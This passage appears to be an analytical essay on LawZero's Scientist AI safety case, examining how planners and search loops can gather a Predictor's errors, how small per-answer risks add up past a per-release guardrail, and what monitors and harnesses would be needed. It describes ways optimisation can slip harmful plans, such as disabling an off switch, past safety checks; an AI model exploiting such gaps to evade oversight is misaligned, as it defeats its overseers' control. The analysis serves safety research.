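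How much harm this does depends on the amount of selection. If a share *r* of Predictors is dangerous after honest training, and a company picks from *N* independently trained versions, the chance that it picks a dangerous one is at most *Nr*. With *r* at one in a billion and 100 versions, that is at most one in ten million. Selection over several generations is worse, because the factors of *N* can multiply if each generation consists of variations on the last winner. Ten rounds of choosing from 100 could in the worst case raise the dangerous share by a factor of 10²⁰. Reinforcement learning from the planner's results applies selection pressure at every training step, so no small factor limits its effect.

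### How a search can gather scattered errors

Within the safety case, a planner most threatens the argument that coordinated errors are rare. This claim does not appear in LawZero's papers, and the reasoning that follows is an inference from their mathematics.

Bengio and colleagues work through an idealised case in which a Predictor's errors are equally likely to point in any direction. Suppose there are a million possible queries, and every Predictor in the band has the same total squared error. Suppose also that a certain harm requires errors on 100 particular queries, and that those errors must account for at least 0.1% of the total squared error, which is ten times the average share for 100 queries. By the paper's formula, the proportion of Predictors with such errors is at most about 10⁻³⁰⁴.

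Now suppose a search chooses the 100 queries after training. In almost all of these Predictors, the 100 largest errors in the harmful direction make up about 0.16% of the total, so a search that could build its plan from any 100 queries would nearly always succeed. The coordination comes from the search, since the Predictor's errors are as random as before.

A real planner falls somewhere between these extremes, because most sets of 100 queries don't form a working plan. How the loop finds plans matters more than how many there are. The paper allows a harm to have several error patterns and multiplies the bound by the number of patterns. A million patterns fixed in advance would raise the bound only from 10⁻³⁰⁴ to 10⁻²⁹⁸. But there are about 10⁴⁴² ways to pick 100 queries from a million, and a search guided by the Predictor's answers can look for the sets with the largest errors.

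The designers write that reliably reaching a rare outcome takes optimisation guided by a signal of how close one is, and they keep that signal out of training. A planner's scores can provide one. Suppose a bad plan looks good only if the Predictor makes five separate errors, and each error appears in one of every hundred variations of the relevant part of the plan. Finding such a plan by drafting whole plans at random would take ten billion attempts on average. If the score improves with each error, a search that varies one part at a time and keeps each improvement would take about 500.

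The paper defines a dangerous Predictor by what happens when people use its answers, so the same Predictor can be safe when it answers separate questions and dangerous inside a planner. A small *R*_shell for separate questions is therefore not evidence of a small *R*_shell for planning.

### Small risks that add up

The guardrail checks one release at a time. It withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by a threshold α or more, compared with withholding it. The limit *A*_safe applies to everything the system releases over its deployment. Bengio and colleagues warn that many answers can each pass the guardrail's check and together exceed *A*_safe.

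Suppose the risk starts at one in a million, and each answer adds 0.01 to the log-odds, too little to trigger the guardrail. If the additions simply add up, the risk grows like this:

| Answers released | Total added to the log-odds | Risk of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 in 1,000,000 |
| 500 | 5 | about 1 in 6,700 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2.2% |
| 1,500 | 15 | 77% |

A person asking ten questions a day would need more than three months to reach the fourth row. A planner comparing a thousand plans could reach it in one round if every answer contributed to the harm, but most answers about discarded plans probably wouldn't.

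However, the risks added by individual answers may not sum to the risk of the whole run. The guardrail's estimate for each answer assumes that the system will treat all other queries as usual. Suppose ten different answers would each be enough to enable the harm. If the system is going to release the other nine anyway, withholding the tenth makes no difference, so the guardrail estimates its added risk as zero. The same is true of each of the ten, so the guardrail could release them all. A planner that submits queries about many versions of one plan would often create this situation. Comparing the whole run with a policy of releasing nothing, as *A*_safe does, would expose the problem.

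The paper names several remedies without working them out. If the number of releases is limited, designers could divide *A*_safe among them. With *A*_safe = 1 and 1,000 releases, each answer could add at most 0.001. But if the harm estimates had random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, the guardrail would withhold 46% of completely harmless answers.

A running risk budget avoids a strict limit on each answer. The scaffold subtracts the estimated risk of every released answer from the budget and stops when the budget runs out. Random errors are a problem here too, because the guardrail counts increases in risk but treats decreases as zero. With the same errors, about 250 harmless answers would use up a budget of 1. The designers could reset the budget after each task, but ten tasks with a budget of 1 each would allow the same total risk as the 1,000 answers in the table. The paper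 leaves the choice among resets, running totals and changing thresholds to future work.

The theorem also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. This is usually true when somebody asks a question and gets no reply, but it may be false when a planner stops after draining half the coolant from a factory's furnace. Bengio and colleagues say that an agentic system would need a cautious default action in such cases.

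The safety case also requires that a perfect Predictor, one that gives the exact posterior, would keep the whole deployment within *A*_safe when placed behind the guardrail. This can fail for a planner even if every answer is correct, because the plan that disables the off switch may score best on an accurate forecast. The perfect Predictor would then be dangerous by the paper's definition, and so would most Predictors that closely resemble it. That puts *R*_shell near 1 and makes the bound worthless. Better training would then only bring the system closer to an unsafe target.

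### Bengio's claim about a safe agent

Bengio made a much stronger claim about agents in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast than in his safety paper. He said that the same mathematics could support an agent with the same kind of safety guarantees. The host, Rob Wiblin, dates the recording to April 16, 2026, before the paper appeared.

Bengio starts from a design that resembles the planner, in which someone asks the Predictor how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and builds a policy (a rule for choosing actions) from the answers. He warned that searching too hard is dangerous, because a clever policy trained separately from the guardrail can find actions that the guardrail wrongly approves. He considered the guardrail's position hopeless in a fully adversarial contest.

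Bengio's solution is to train a single neural network as both the policy, which answers questions about which action to take, and the guardrail, which answers questions about harm. The network also estimates how uncertain its answers are, and training avoids optimising the policy hard where the guardrail is uncertain. He said the guarantee comes from penalising departures from the Bayesian target and adding random noise during training, and doesn't formally depend on the uncertainty estimates. He expected the chance of the agent achieving a difficult harmful goal to be astronomically small.

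One rule that fits this description picks each action *a* with probability

π(*a*) = *Q*(*a*|*x*) *Q*(*g*|*x*, do(*a*)) / *s*,

where *Q*(*a*|*x*) is how likely the action was before anyone considered the goal, *g* means that the system meets both goals, and *s* is the average of *Q*(*g*|*x*, do(*a*)) over all actions, weighted by *Q*(*a*|*x*). No action can become more than 1/*s* times as likely as it was before. If half of all plans would succeed, even a plan that the Predictor wrongly rates at 100% at most doubles its chance of selection. A planner that takes the maximum would pick that plan every time. But if only one plan in a thousand is likely to succeed, the limit is a factor of 1,000. The protection is therefore weakest for the hard goals that make a capable agent worth building.

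The proof for the Predictor doesn't transfer to such an agent without further argument. Bengio assumes that the training target is harmless, so that harm requires a departure from it. The Predictor's target is a set of honest answers, but an agent's target is a way of acting, and its safety depends on how both goals are worded. A safety goal that requires the off switch to keep working would rule out plans to disable it, but wouldn't rule out harms that nobody thought to include.

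The argument about *C*_bad also becomes harder. Training a Predictor gives no reward for causing anything, so nothing in that training favours dangerous versions. Training an agent has to favour versions that achieve goals. If gaining money or access helps with many goals, the training signal may no longer be neutral between safe and dangerous versions. The modified training Bengio mentioned may address this, but LawZero doesn't appear to have published the mathematics. LawZero lists no paper on a safe agent on its research page, but this is only weak evidence that it hasn't published one, because it doesn't list the 2026 safety paper there either.

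The safety paper, first released about ten weeks after the interview, says only that its guarantees do not prevent anyone from using the Predictor in an agentic system. This fits Bengio's statement in the interview that the coming paper would cover the non-agentic version. The claim about agents therefore describes a research result that others cannot yet check.

It is also unclear whether the agent would perform well. A reader of Wiblin's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum asked how a system that only learns to predict could match agents trained directly by reinforcement learning. Bengio expects an agentic Scientist AI to need about as much computation as the leading models, and said LawZero could not pay for this alone.

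In September 2026, Lu and Bengio described a more conventional arrangement. An external scaffold receives the goal, makes a plan and proposes actions, and the Predictor estimates the benefits and harms of important actions before the scaffold carries them out. In their example, the Predictor estimates whether a software patch will fix a weakness, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. Fixed criteria then determine whether the patch goes ahead, needs a person's approval or is replaced by a safer alternative.

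Lu and Bengio combine the Predictor with several overlapping protections, which they present as defence in depth, but they offer no theorem for the combined system. A harness limits the system's permissions and network connections, and independent programs check its actions. A separate monitor receives copies of its actions and network activity through a one-way channel, without querying the agent or changing its inputs. Some of these controls could stop a plan that exploits an error in the Predictor. For example, a harness that lets users cancel only their own bookings would have prevented the incident at the gym without needing a forecast.

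### What each loop would need

The conditions get stricter as the loop gains more influence over what happens. They all assume that the Predictor meets the paper's requirements and that nobody trains or selects it based on the loop's results.

| Loop | Further conditions for keeping the safety case |
|---|---|
| A thinking loop that averages answers | The scaffold chooses intermediate statements without favouring either answer, and reports the average instead of the highest result |
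| An experiment loop | The scaffold records every result, and a guardrail checks each experiment with the earlier ones in its context |
| A planner whose user makes the decisions | The risk limit covers the whole series of answers, and the user can recognise and stop bad plans |
| An automatic planner | The number of actions has a limit, stopping is safe at every point, and the designers have evidence that even an exact posterior would stay within *A*_safe when searching for this goal |
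| A planner that rewrites its scaffold | Every new version meets all the conditions for an automatic planner before it runs |

The thinking loop comes closest to keeping the whole safety case, because the paper's definition of the Predictor already includes averaging over the Explainer's statements. The experiment loop can meet its conditions with ordinary record-keeping and a guardrail, but the theorem no longer covers it once the scaffold counts as agentic. The loop's safety then depends on a short additional argument about a known list of experiments, which a laboratory could plausibly supply.

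The designers would also have to estimate *R*_shell again for the automatic planner, with the search included. A fixed list of plans, drafted before anyone sees the Predictor's scores, would make this much easier because the search could not follow the scores toward errors. But the planner could then no longer improve plans over several rounds, which is a large part of what users want from it.
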